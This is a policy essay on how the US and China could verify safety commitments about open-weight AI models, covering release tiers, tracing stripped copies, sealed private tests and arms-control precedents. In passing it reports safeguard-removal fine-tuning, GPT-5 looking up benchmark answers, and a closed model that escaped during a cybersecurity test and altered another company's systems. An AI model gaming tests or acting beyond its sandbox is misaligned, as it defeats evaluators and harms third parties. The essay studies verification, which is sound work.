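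Under its policy of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek tests open models without external filters and sets conditions for publishing weights. The company assesses downloadable models and hosted services separately, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). ChinaTechNews adds that a model approved for the hosted service does not automatically qualify for open release. For open weights, DeepSeek compares the candidate with existing models in each of the policy's four risk areas.

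| Tier | Candidate's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis against the company's red lines, further safeguards and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The committee's approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

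A model gets a separate tier in each area, so one with average general ability can still be L3 in biology. By these rules, Kimi K3 would probably have been L2 for cyberattacks in July, because it did better than GLM-5.2, then the most cyber-capable open model, but much worse than the leading closed models. DeepSeek would have had to consider releasing such a model in phases. It would also have had to prioritize safeguards that keep working after release, according to the Chinese journalist 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

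Comparing a candidate with existing models simplifies verification, because officials can run the models through the same tests without agreeing on how much hacking ability is too much. A mistake in the setup will often affect both scores. The comparison also shows what a release adds, since a criminal gains little from a new model that is no better than one already available.

The drawback is that the tiers shift as other models are released. Once Kimi K3's weights are public, a slightly weaker model counts as L1 and gets only the standard assessment. As closed models improve, a level of hacking ability that counts as L3 today will drop to L2 without becoming any less dangerous. Several companies could each release a model slightly better than the last, adding up to a large increase in risk even though no single release added much. DeepSeek plans to record each model's cumulative contribution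 to risk as well as its marginal one, which may help. A treaty would still be safer if it set a fixed upper limit as well as comparing each model with others.

A foreign government could check DeepSeek's choice between L1 and L2 by running its own tests on the candidate and the best existing open model. L3 would be harder to check because the reference models are closed, and only their developers can switch off the filters that lower their scores. UK AISI and CAISI had such access to American models for the Kimi K3 comparison. Chinese testers would probably need American companies' help.

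The safety margin for L3 is the hardest part to verify. DeepSeek will document it internally but hasn't promised to publish it, and the committee that approves the release consists of at least seven people from the company's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The policy keeps the staff who evaluate a model independent of those who manage its release, which is a sensible internal control, but a rival government can't observe whether it works.

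*DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that DeepSeek may pause a release, switch to a different version or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is unacceptable. DeepSeek can take these steps only before it publishes the weights. The policy binds only DeepSeek, so its competitors may still publish models that DeepSeek would hold back. To make commitment 5, China would have to impose a similar rule on every developer.

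### The American exemption for open models

Washington would also have difficulty with such a promise. Trump's June order set up a voluntary review in which developers of the most capable models give the government early access for cybersecurity tests. Officials described the details to leading AI companies on 4 August. The review would leave out open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

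Xinhua, citing people familiar with the plan, reports that the review covers closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities. Developers and officials may interpret that phrase differently, so it isn't clear which models qualify. Xinhua adds that open models might come under review later if their abilities improved sharply.

Nine days after the meeting, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. Officials had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that the big companies received.

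The secrecy affects verification as well as competition, because China can't check whether American developers follow rules it can't read. If the United States asked for 30 days' notice of Chinese open releases while exempting its own, Beijing would have an obvious reason to refuse.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the Georgetown professor MacCarthy (2026) traces open models' exemption from the review partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association against proposals to restrict Chinese open models. He agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea but doesn't think it follows that open models should skip safety reviews. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights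 of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which under the exemption wouldn't need the review that its closed predecessor would have needed.

The review should measure what an open model can do with its safeguards removed, as commitment 5 requires. That result still holds after users strip out the refusals, which answers the usual objection that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply, that people can also get around the safeguards on closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them. That is true, but a closed model's developer can detect the abuse and cut off the customer.

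MacCarthy calls the review "voluntary in name only" because companies that don't cooperate risk export controls or some other intervention. But that threat is a weak basis for a treaty. If Washington promised that no American developer would publish a model above the threshold, it would need a reliable way to stop a developer that wanted to publish one.

### Whether Beijing will restrict open releases

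Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing can stop a release, through the law or by other means. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, infers that officials considered the risk from publishing models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

The day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster points out that Xi also called for stronger risk awareness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Some observers took the open-source remark as a firm commitment to open models, but Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

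Open models have brought China customers, prestige and a way to challenge expensive American products. They also suit start-ups that lack the chips to serve every user themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will outweigh these benefits, because the state already monitors its internet closely and running the most capable models can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to lead China to restrict releases. China might also be blamed, as it was over Covid, if a Chinese model caused a disaster abroad. Evidence that a model could help create a new pathogen might change officials' minds too, though they could respond by requiring better safeguards instead of banning releases.

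Mark Witzke, a scholar at the University of California San Diego quoted by Shen (2026), thinks China may follow the United States in deciding that the strongest models are too dangerous to release, especially openly.

Chinese officials may also believe they have time. Several Chinese experts told Webster that because American models are ahead, any extraordinary danger will probably appear in the United States first, and Beijing could then block the next open releases. UK AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in cyber tasks, so Beijing might have about half a year to act. But this strategy works only if American companies disclose what went wrong, which gives Beijing a practical reason to want a channel for detailed incident reports.

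If Chinese companies withheld model weights, that wouldn't show that Beijing had imposed a limit. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba kept the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 models closed, which Webster thinks was most likely a business decision. It went back to publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. The motive doesn't matter for commitment 5, which requires only that no such release happens. But a government that wants to know whether the promise will hold under pressure should look for a published rule or a case where officials stopped a company from releasing a model.

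### Tracing modified copies

After a release, anyone can alter the model and share the result. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers have also found versions fine-tuned for malicious tasks. The number of copies with disabled safeguards is unknown because public listings include duplicates and omit private copies.

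Commitment 6 requires hosting sites to remove stripped copies, which someone must first identify. A hash identifies only exact copies, so investigators have to compare the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a stripped copy's weights remain close to its parent's, while separately trained models have unrelated weights.

Someone who wants to hide a copy's origin can rescale its weights, as Rosati and colleagues did with the *Deep Ignorance* models, or rearrange parts of the network without changing the answers. An investigator who expects these changes can often reverse them. Comparing weights won't reveal the origin of a new model trained from scratch on the original's answers. Casper and colleagues list tracing as an area with unsolved technical problems for open models, partly because a model may pass through several developers in different countries before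 reaching its final user.

Tracing shows which model a stripped copy came from, but not who removed its safeguards. A dangerous copy of a Chinese model is therefore no evidence that a Chinese company or agency removed them. The investigator also has to test the copy, since most fine-tuned models are harmless adaptations for business or research.

### What hosting sites can remove

An inspector could check commitment 6 by reporting a sample of stripped copies and counting how many remain online after the deadline. The inspector should file some reports through the site's ordinary complaints form, without mentioning the government, in case the site handles official complaints faster.

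Removal speed matters because people keep uploading new copies. If users posted 20 stripped copies a week and the site took five days to remove each one, about 14 would be online at any time. Cutting the delay to one day would reduce that to about three. A site could do better by scanning new files as they arrive, but it would have to look for whole models and for small add-on files that contain only the changes that remove the refusals. Users apply these changes to an official copy.

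A removal rule would also hinder useful work. Researchers share models stripped of their safeguards so that others can repeat their experiments, and defenders use them to study attacks that ordinary models refuse to discuss. Negotiators could let sites keep such copies behind an identity check, but a single approved user could put a copy back into circulation by leaking it.

Opponents of removal doubt that it achieves much. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that governments still ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though criminals ignore the law. Most people would have to get a banned model from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these are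 subject to American law.

MacCarthy is right that a ban would make dangerous models less convenient. How much this helps depends on their size. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs expensive hardware that many misusers would have to rent, and a cloud company could refuse them if it knew what they were running. A smaller model can run on a home computer. People can also keep copies on a disk or pass them directly to each other, and neither government can search every disk. Commitment 6 can reduce the number of casual misusers but won't stop a group that already has a copy.

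MacCarthy sees sites outside American jurisdiction as the main gap in enforcement and wants China's help to close it. The United States and China already cooperate against child pornography networks and online scam centres, which suggests they can agree on removals when both want the material gone.

### After a failed test

A government that finds a breach should usually raise it privately first. It could use the incident channel that the two countries agreed to set up in September to send the file's hash, the test settings and enough examples for the other side to repeat the result. This would expose an honest mistake, such as testing the wrong version, before either government made a public accusation. The developer couldn't recall the weights, but it could delay its next release and fix the fault there.

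The government also has to decide what to tell the public. Companies that use the model need to know if it is unsafe, but a warning that includes a working jailbreak would help criminals. Officials could publish the type of weakness and its severity, and share the jailbreak itself only with the developer and other trusted testers.

A government can restrict the model at home on its own. It could bar its agencies from using the model, or order hosting sites and cloud companies to drop it. These measures would reduce casual misuse but also take a tool away from defenders such as Hugging Face, which used a Chinese open model to investigate the attack on its systems.

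A ban would also put some financial pressure on the developer, even though the weights are free. According to Webster, Moonshot and Alibaba both seek a share of the revenue from outside companies that host their models, so losing American hosts would cost them money. MacCarthy would go further and bar any model, open or closed, from the US market unless it complied with American safety rules. He thinks this would give Washington more leverage in talks with Beijing.

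Retaliation is riskier when a safety complaint is mixed up with other disputes. MacCarthy writes that some American officials had suggested export controls on Chinese open models in response to alleged copying from American ones. If the same officials later restricted a model over weak safeguards, Beijing could easily conclude that safety was a pretext. A list of penalties agreed before any breach would make that suspicion harder to sustain.

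If a rival publishes a model above the threshold, a government would do better to suspend some other benefit, such as the early access it gives the rival's testers, than to release dangerous models of its own. Abandoning the same promise would be the most direct retaliation, but it would also help criminals. If the United States responded to a Chinese release by letting its own companies do the same, criminals anywhere could use the American models too, including against American targets.

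## Getting a rival government to believe the results

A government can act on its own test of a rival's open model without convincing anyone else. But if it wants the rival to admit a breach and fix the next release, it needs evidence the rival will accept.

The most convincing evidence is a test that the accused government can repeat. If American testers find a $500 fine-tuning method that removes a Chinese model's refusals, they can hand it over, and Chinese engineers can try it on their own copy. It is harder to prove that a model answers 8 percent of harmful requests when the limit is 5 percent. To check that figure, the engineers would need to see the requests, which the testers have good reasons to keep secret.

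### Public questions and secret questions

A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to refuse those and little else. Questions also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence that test questions had got into the training data of about half of 31 models. Models with web access can also look up the answers. CAISI found three cases of OpenAI's GPT-5 doing this on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges.

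Publishing the questions could also help criminals. The grading checklist may be more dangerous than the questions, because it lists the details a useful answer would contain.

Keeping everything secret avoids these problems but leaves the accused with nothing to check. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, a 2024 paper on cryptographic proofs of test results, calls scores on a private test "information-free in a vacuum". A Chinese official who reads that a model answered too many biology requests can't tell whether the requests were about enhancing a virus or ordinary genetics.

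CAISI's GLM-5.2 report shows how much a government may be willing to disclose. CAISI wrote both sets of safeguard questions itself and calls both private.

| | Cyber requests | Biology requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 30 | Withheld |
| Topics | Planning attacks, writing exploits, sabotage, evading defences | "Sensitive" biology, with no further detail |
| Wording | Withheld | Withheld |
| Jailbreaks | The best of 30 public ones for each model, but not which one | Public ones, but not how many or which |
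| Grading | AI graders, plus a checklist for each request that CAISI withholds | The same |

CAISI is much more open about how it ran the model. It lists the version of the weights, the types of chip, the source of its settings and the developer's scores that it reproduced. A Chinese laboratory could copy most of this setup but would have to write its own questions.

China could most easily check CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to build an exploit, because the ten tasks CAISI used came from the public ExploitBench. CAISI doesn't say which ten, but a Chinese laboratory could run all 41 ExploitBench tasks and count the refusals. China has no such way to check the biology finding, so an American official who wanted to persuade Beijing should start with the exploit finding.

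American testing may become more secret. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the cyber benchmark under President Trump's June order will be classified, and government laboratories already test Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret environment. The US government could hardly show China the test questions to convince it of the results.

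### Simple remedies and their weaknesses

The simplest compromise is to publish the method but not the questions, as CAISI largely does. Outsiders can then spot errors in the setup, but they can't reproduce the result, because two sets of questions that fit the same description may produce very different results. ZURB, a design company, reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks, whereas CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests. SaferAI tested the hosted service and CAISI tested the bare weights, but a hosted service would normally refuse more, so the choice of tasks is the likelier explanation for the difference.

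Alternatively, both governments could run the same questions on the same downloaded weights. If their results roughly matched, neither could plausibly say that the other had misconfigured the model or invented its replies. They could still disagree about whether a reply was harmful. The side that wrote the questions would also have to reveal them, so this method works best for public tests and for topics where the questions themselves do little harm.

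The American and Chinese governments could also each write half of the questions. But each could pass its half to its own developers, so neither half would be a good test of models from the country that wrote it. Judging each country's models only on the half its rival wrote would bring back the original distrust. To check for bias, the governments could first try both halves on older open models from both countries, whose developers can't have trained on the new questions. If each half made the other country's models look worse, at least one half would probably be slanted.

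A government can also publish a hash of its questions before the test and show the questions to an agreed referee afterwards. *TRUCE* (2024) warns that without the hash, the owner of a private test could show an auditor good questions and use poor ones in the test itself. But a hash can't show that the questions were fair, or stop a government from preparing several sets and revealing only the one that suits it.

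### A sealed test, step by step

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a procedure that deals with most of these tricks. The owner of a secret dataset commits to its contents with hashes, and a random number that nobody controls then determines which items the owner must reveal.

The table adapts the published procedure to a hypothetical promise that a Chinese model will answer at most 5 percent of an agreed class of cyber requests. It also adds the referee and the sealed grades.

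| Step | What happens | What China learns | What the United States learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before the model's release, American testers write 1,000 requests with grading rules and publish a hash of each | The number of requests | Nothing new |
| 2 | The Chinese developer publishes the weights, and both sides record the file's hash | That both have the same file | The same |
| 3 | The American testers run the requests, announce 80 harmful answers and publish hashes of every reply and grade | The claimed rate of 8 percent | Which requests the model answered |
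| 4 | At a time fixed in advance, a public random number selects 100 requests | Which hashes the Americans must open | The same |
| 5 | The Americans hand over those 100 requests, with replies and grades, and Chinese testers rerun them | The wording of a tenth of the test, and whether the grading was fair | Which requests or grades China disputes |
| 6 | The referee reads all 80 requests that produced harmful answers, with the replies | The referee's verdict | The same |

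In step 1, the testers add a secret random string to each request before hashing it. Otherwise Chinese testers could guess likely requests, hash them and look for matches.

Sealing the grades in step 3 stops the Americans from correcting unfair grades after they learn which requests China will see. *Design and Analysis of Secure Exam Protocols* (2015) describes a similar technique that lets a student confirm that an examiner hasn't changed a mark. The graders also shouldn't know which country's model they are grading. In a pilot study for *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026), AI judges changed some of their scores after seeing previously hidden information.

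The random number could come from the League of Entropy, a network whose members jointly produce a new one every three seconds. Neither government could predict or choose it unless enough members colluded.

Checking the sample is a good way to catch large-scale cheating. Suppose the model really answers 5 percent of fair requests. To make that look like 8 percent, the Americans would have to slip in about 30 unfair requests, perhaps ones outside the agreed class. A sample of 100 would include at least one of these 96 percent of the time. Honest testers also write a few unfair requests, so the two sides should agree beforehand how many would invalidate the test.

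Small-scale cheating is harder to catch. With a limit of 1 percent, ten unfair requests could double the apparent rate of harmful answers for a model exactly at the limit, and the sample would have a 35 percent chance of missing all ten. The referee therefore reads every request that produced a harmful answer. Requests the model refused don't count against China, so the referee can ignore them. The sample is still useful because it lets Chinese testers check part of the evidence without relying on the referee.

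The Americans could also secretly seal five versions of the test and submit only the one whose sample happened to look fair. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if each version had ten unfair requests, this would raise the chance of escaping detection from 35 to 88 percent. To prevent this, they have several independent servers register the hashes, and each server accepts only one set under an agreed name. The rule holds if at least one of the required servers is honest, so China could run one itself and wouldn't have to trust the rest.

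Every test uses up 100 secret questions, because Chinese developers can train later models to refuse them. The procedure also works only for questions written in advance. An expert who adjusts each jailbreak to the model's last reply can't seal the whole conversation beforehand, though the referee can repeat a successful attack. For biological weapons, even 100 questions may be too many for a rival to see, so only the referee should see them.

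A secure computer could do some of the referee's work. Trask and colleagues used Nvidia hardware to test a closed Google model so that Google couldn't see the questions and the testers couldn't see the weights. They call keeping questions secret "trivial" with an open model, so for open models the hardware would mainly be useful for producing a signed record of which software had run.

That record may not persuade the Chinese government. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees fail if the hardware maker and the cloud provider collude. In their pilot, these were Nvidia and Google, both American companies, so the Chinese government would have to believe that the US government couldn't pressure them to collude. A machine that both governments inspected together would be more convincing.

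### Third-country testers and joint exercises

A referee needs skilled testers and some independence from both governments. The UK AI Security Institute has skilled testers, but it works closely with CAISI, so Beijing could reasonably see it as on the American side.

Singapore may be a better candidate. Its AI safety institute ran a private test on Google's model using the same secure hardware. Dong, the Tsinghua scholar who wants proof instead of promises, also names Singapore among the places whose scientists should work on verifiable safety. But Singapore depends on good relations with both powers and might hesitate to rule against either. Two referees, one chosen by each side, could help if both sides agreed beforehand what would happen when the referees disagreed.

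Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes a neutral international testing agency whose assessments all governments would accept. Such an agency would take time to build, and governments would argue over its staff and test questions. It is more realistic for governments to start by agreeing on a referee for a single test.

Joint exercises let each participant watch the others work. UK AISI and CAISI used both public and private tests on Kimi K3. Agreement between two institutes makes a simple mistake less likely, but neither China nor Moonshot could check the private tests.

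A former State Department official writing in Just Security wants standing joint assessments among American allies, partly to make it harder for Beijing to dismiss any restrictions as protectionism. Such assessments might well persuade allied governments and businesses. China has less reason to be persuaded by a group it can't join, and would probably give more weight to a small exercise that included its own testers.

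### What rivals can safely work on together

Joint testing could help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) rates each of four areas of work for four kinds of risk.

| Area | Pushes AI abilities forward everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
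| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols and standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The researchers consider verification research and protocols the easier areas. Verification usually means checking a claim somebody has already made, so it needn't uncover new abilities. Protocols mostly record what both sides know. Verification still has risks, because inspectors may learn about a data centre's security, or a rival may hide a flaw in a jointly built tool and use it to fake compliance. The researchers suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

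Evaluation and red-teaming could reveal more. A developer can use testers' elicitation techniques to improve its products. For example, testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some models. Anyone trying to build a dangerous skill can also use a good measure of that skill to track their progress. Test questions about weapons or cyberattacks may reveal specialist knowledge, including what a government knows about its own weak points.

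Joint testing can also give a rival privileged access to models and computers, though this matters less for open models.

Bucknall and colleagues didn't rule out work on evaluations and didn't try to weigh the benefits of each area. All of them worked at Western institutions, so a Chinese team might rate the risks differently.

Neither government wants dangerous skills to spread, so Asia Society suggests that biological and nuclear risks could be a good early topic. But test questions on these risks are among the hardest to share. The two governments could agree on a sealed-test procedure and try it first on a less sensitive subject, such as online scams, which they already cooperate to fight.

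### Whether open models belong in the talks

Loke and Casper argue in The Wire China that open models are a practical place to start because both governments want them to flourish and anyone can inspect the weights. They propose that technical and policy experts meet regularly, with advice from AI developers, and suggest these meetings could later lead to shared standards for high-risk models. They are right that anyone can inspect the weights, but the dispute over secret questions shows that access alone won't settle whether a model is safe enough.

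*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping open-source policy and export controls out of US-China talks. China has built its AI strategy around open models, so it would see pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its industry. The paper also notes that the United States doesn't restrict its own open models. It still recommends that experts discuss how to test and secure open models, with both sides sharing methods but not trading concessions.

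This is more modest than what Loke and Casper want, and it would postpone all six candidate commitments. It is also closer to what the two governments plan. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they will share testing methods in the new dialogue. Sharing methods would create no commitment to verify, but it could give both sides practice in reading each other's results. MacCarthy has separately supported using access to the American market as leverage over China, which could revive the suspicion that he and Schonander want to avoid.

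Dong would start with verification rather than wait for trust. Dong thinks third parties should run repeatable tests and the two countries should design the checks together, but accepts that the countries will still argue about where the red lines go and where the test data comes from. The sealed test meets some of these demands, but Dong also wants continuous checks because models change quickly.

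Some American critics want testing to support a tougher policy. The former official writing in Just Security would publish test results, use them to write standards and then restrict Chinese models that posed a risk. The official also wants to "degrade China's AI developers", mainly through stronger export controls, because their models may help the Chinese military and some of the developers allegedly depend on smuggled chips and copying from American models. Publishing evidence before restricting a model is fairer than restricting it without evidence, but Beijing has reason to doubt a test if the tester's government has said it wants to weaken the developer.

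Another argument for the talks is that they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to former American officials quoted in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. This argument may win support in Washington, but it gives Chinese participants a reason to say less.

### Safety findings as trade weapons

Chinese officials have reason to fear that a safety complaint is really about trade. The September talks on AI took place during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists accusations of AI theft among the obstacles to cooperation. Dong complains that American safety terms have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy".

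Some Americans share this concern. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that calling Chinese open models too risky while accepting American ones would make safety "a smokescreen for protectionism". But China also controls access to its market. The same article notes that every developer, Chinese or foreign, must pass a review of its model's content before offering it to the Chinese public.

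Washington could ease the fear by testing American open models the same way and publishing bad results as well as good ones. It should also set the pass mark before testing. The former official in Just Security predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing standards that nobody has written yet, which makes the outcome look decided in advance.

Misuse tests should also be separate from political tests. CAISI measures how often Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and the former official would include ideology in the safety standards. A model that refused every request for help with a weapon could then fail because of its answers about Tiananmen Square. Washington may have good reasons to study propaganda, but it shouldn't use the results as evidence that misuse safeguards are weak.

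A decision against a government's own interests would be more persuasive than any of these rules. If Washington cleared a Chinese model that had passed, or restricted an American one that had failed, Beijing would have evidence that the results mattered more than the developer's nationality. China could earn similar trust by publishing a government test in which a leading Chinese model did badly.

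### Whether each side has a counterpart

Neither government has a single institution that can test a model, negotiate over the result and make a developer respond. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap", because the people who know most about testing usually lack the power to act on what they find.

CAISI comes closest on the American side. It has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the government, but it can't block a release, and its agreements with developers are voluntary. It is also subject to political pressure. In April 2026, the White House removed its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations while they carried out the president's order. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results in July, so the pause was either short or partial. Still, if officials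 can stop publication, Beijing can't assume it will hear about results that embarrass American developers.

China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. It is a network of institutions and doesn't test models itself, though several members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The academy is on an American export blacklist, which would make working with it awkward. The Cyberspace Administration of China has power over developers because it reviews AI services before the public can use them, but it doesn't specialise in dangerous capabilities. The foreign ministry can lead the diplomacy but has to rely on outside experts for the technical work.

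MacCarthy and Schonander blame the weak results of the 2024 Geneva talks partly on mismatched teams, with the United States sending technical experts and China sending political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society, however, describes the American team as generalists too. Public statements also leave unclear who would staff the new incident channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

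The two governments could try a joint test without first reorganising their bureaucracies. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could each run ExploitBench on GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss, compare the refusals and report to a senior official on their own side. All the material is public, and the test would include one model from each country.

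## What arms-control inspection shows about comparable problems

Even a joint test can miss a breach, so officials have to decide how much certainty an agreement needs, a question arms-control negotiators have argued about since the 1950s. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for the US Congress, says that no treaty is "100% verifiable". American officials have instead aimed for "effective verification", which means being confident of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to respond.

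Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms-control adviser, explained this standard in a December 1987 speech, now in the file of the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). A week earlier, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles. Nitze admitted that the Soviets might hide a missile in their vast country, but said they couldn't test it, train troops to use it or maintain a base for it without the Americans noticing, so it would have little military value. The next month, he told the Senate that the Soviets could keep a significant hidden force "only at great cost and risk", according to Belcher's *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (1988).

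Some of Reagan's officials wanted a stricter test, under which the United States would also have to catch violations that did no military harm. They thought a rival that broke small rules freely would make the treaty look worthless. Allan Krass, in a 1985 book for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, concluded that only the looser standard had ever kept a verification system working. He also observed that arguments about verification often conceal arguments about whether arms control is a good idea. The same will probably happen with open models, because someone who wants to ban Chinese models can always demand more certainty than any test could provide.

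### What "significant" and "early enough" mean for a file

Nitze's reasoning worked because both sides already had thousands of warheads, and a few more would have changed little. But one published copy of a model can supply every criminal who wants it, so the significance of a breach depends on what the model lets people do that they couldn't do before. A model that slightly exceeds its limit on harmful answers but is weaker than models already online gives criminals almost nothing new. A single release is a significant violation, however, if the model is the strongest open one so far and can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

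Open models can also be turned to misuse much faster than hidden missiles could be turned into a usable force, which would have taken a state months or years. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would take up 2.8 terabytes and could be downloaded over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in just over six hours. A model the size of gpt-oss-120b would take about 16 minutes. Removing or bypassing the model's refusals may then take less than an hour.

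The possible responses also differ. If the Soviets had deployed extra missiles, NATO could have deployed more of its own, but a government can't offset a criminal's copy of a model by publishing another model. How early the government needs the test result depends on what it hopes to do with that information.

| What the government hopes to do | When it needs the result | Can testing the published file provide it in time? |
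|---|---|---|
| Keep the model away from criminals | Before the developer publishes the weights | No |
| Help defenders prepare | Before attackers learn to use the model well | Sometimes |
| Get the developer to fix its next model | Before the next release | Usually |

The last goal, helping defenders, is realistic. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 a month before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Helping them is more realistic against cyberattacks than biological attacks, because a software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer.

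### Nuclear tests and measurement from a distance

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed them underground, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many on-site inspections an underground ban would need. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered three. They settled for banning the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory.

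Arms-control treaties use the term "national technical means" for monitoring that a state can do alone. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (2014), Ifft, who helped negotiate several of these treaties for the United States, gives satellite imagery, electronic surveillance and intercepted communications as examples. Testing a downloaded model is similar, since a government can also do it alone.

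The test-ban record also contains a warning about measurement. In 1974, the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield, *Y*, from the magnitude, *m*, of the shock waves:

*m* = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*Y*)

The constant *b* is about 0.75, and *a* depends on the rock around the explosion. American scientists knew *a* for their own test site in Nevada. The rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, carried the waves better, so the same bomb produced a higher magnitude there. If the difference was 0.35, the Nevada formula would overestimate Soviet yields by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, and a legal 100-kiloton test would look like an illegal 290-kiloton one.

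In the 1980s, the Reagan administration said Moscow had probably exceeded the 1974 treaty's limit on the yield of nuclear tests, but many seismologists disputed this. The two governments ran a Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. Each exploded a bomb at its own site while the other's scientists took measurements close by, which gave them a reliable yield to compare with seismic readings taken from far away. The treaty took effect in 1990. Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of rivals working together on verification.

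Governments could calibrate tests of AI safeguards in a similar way. Each side would train a model to give harmful answers at a known rate, seal a record of that rate and hand over the model. The other side would measure the rate. If American testers reported 8 percent for a model that Chinese engineers had built to answer 4 percent of the agreed requests, both governments would learn about the error before it caused a diplomatic dispute. They would need several models, because a method that is accurate for one may be inaccurate for another.

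Testers of an open model can run the same file as often as they like, which is a big advantage over seismologists, who get a single set of readings from each explosion. But testing downloads covers only the models that developers choose to publish, whereas seismometers can also detect an explosion that a state wanted to keep secret.

### The promise not to hide things

National technical means became more useful once both sides promised not to obstruct them. In the arms agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union undertook not to interfere with each other's monitoring or deliberately conceal weapons from it. The SALT II Treaty of 1979 also banned encrypting telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight, when doing so would impede verification. But it didn't specify which data the other side needed, so the country testing the missile could decide for itself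 what to encrypt. The 1991 START Treaty ended this discretion by requiring both sides to leave the data unencrypted and exchange recordings of it.

None of the six candidate commitments on open models includes a promise not to impede verification, and one would be worth adding. Developers could promise not to lock abilities behind a password, rescale weights to make fine-tuning look harder, or use licence terms to stop a foreign government from testing. The SALT II experience suggests that the promise should list these practices by name, since a general ban on "impeding verification" would leave each developer to decide what it covers. Tamper resistance would need an exception because it also protects the public.

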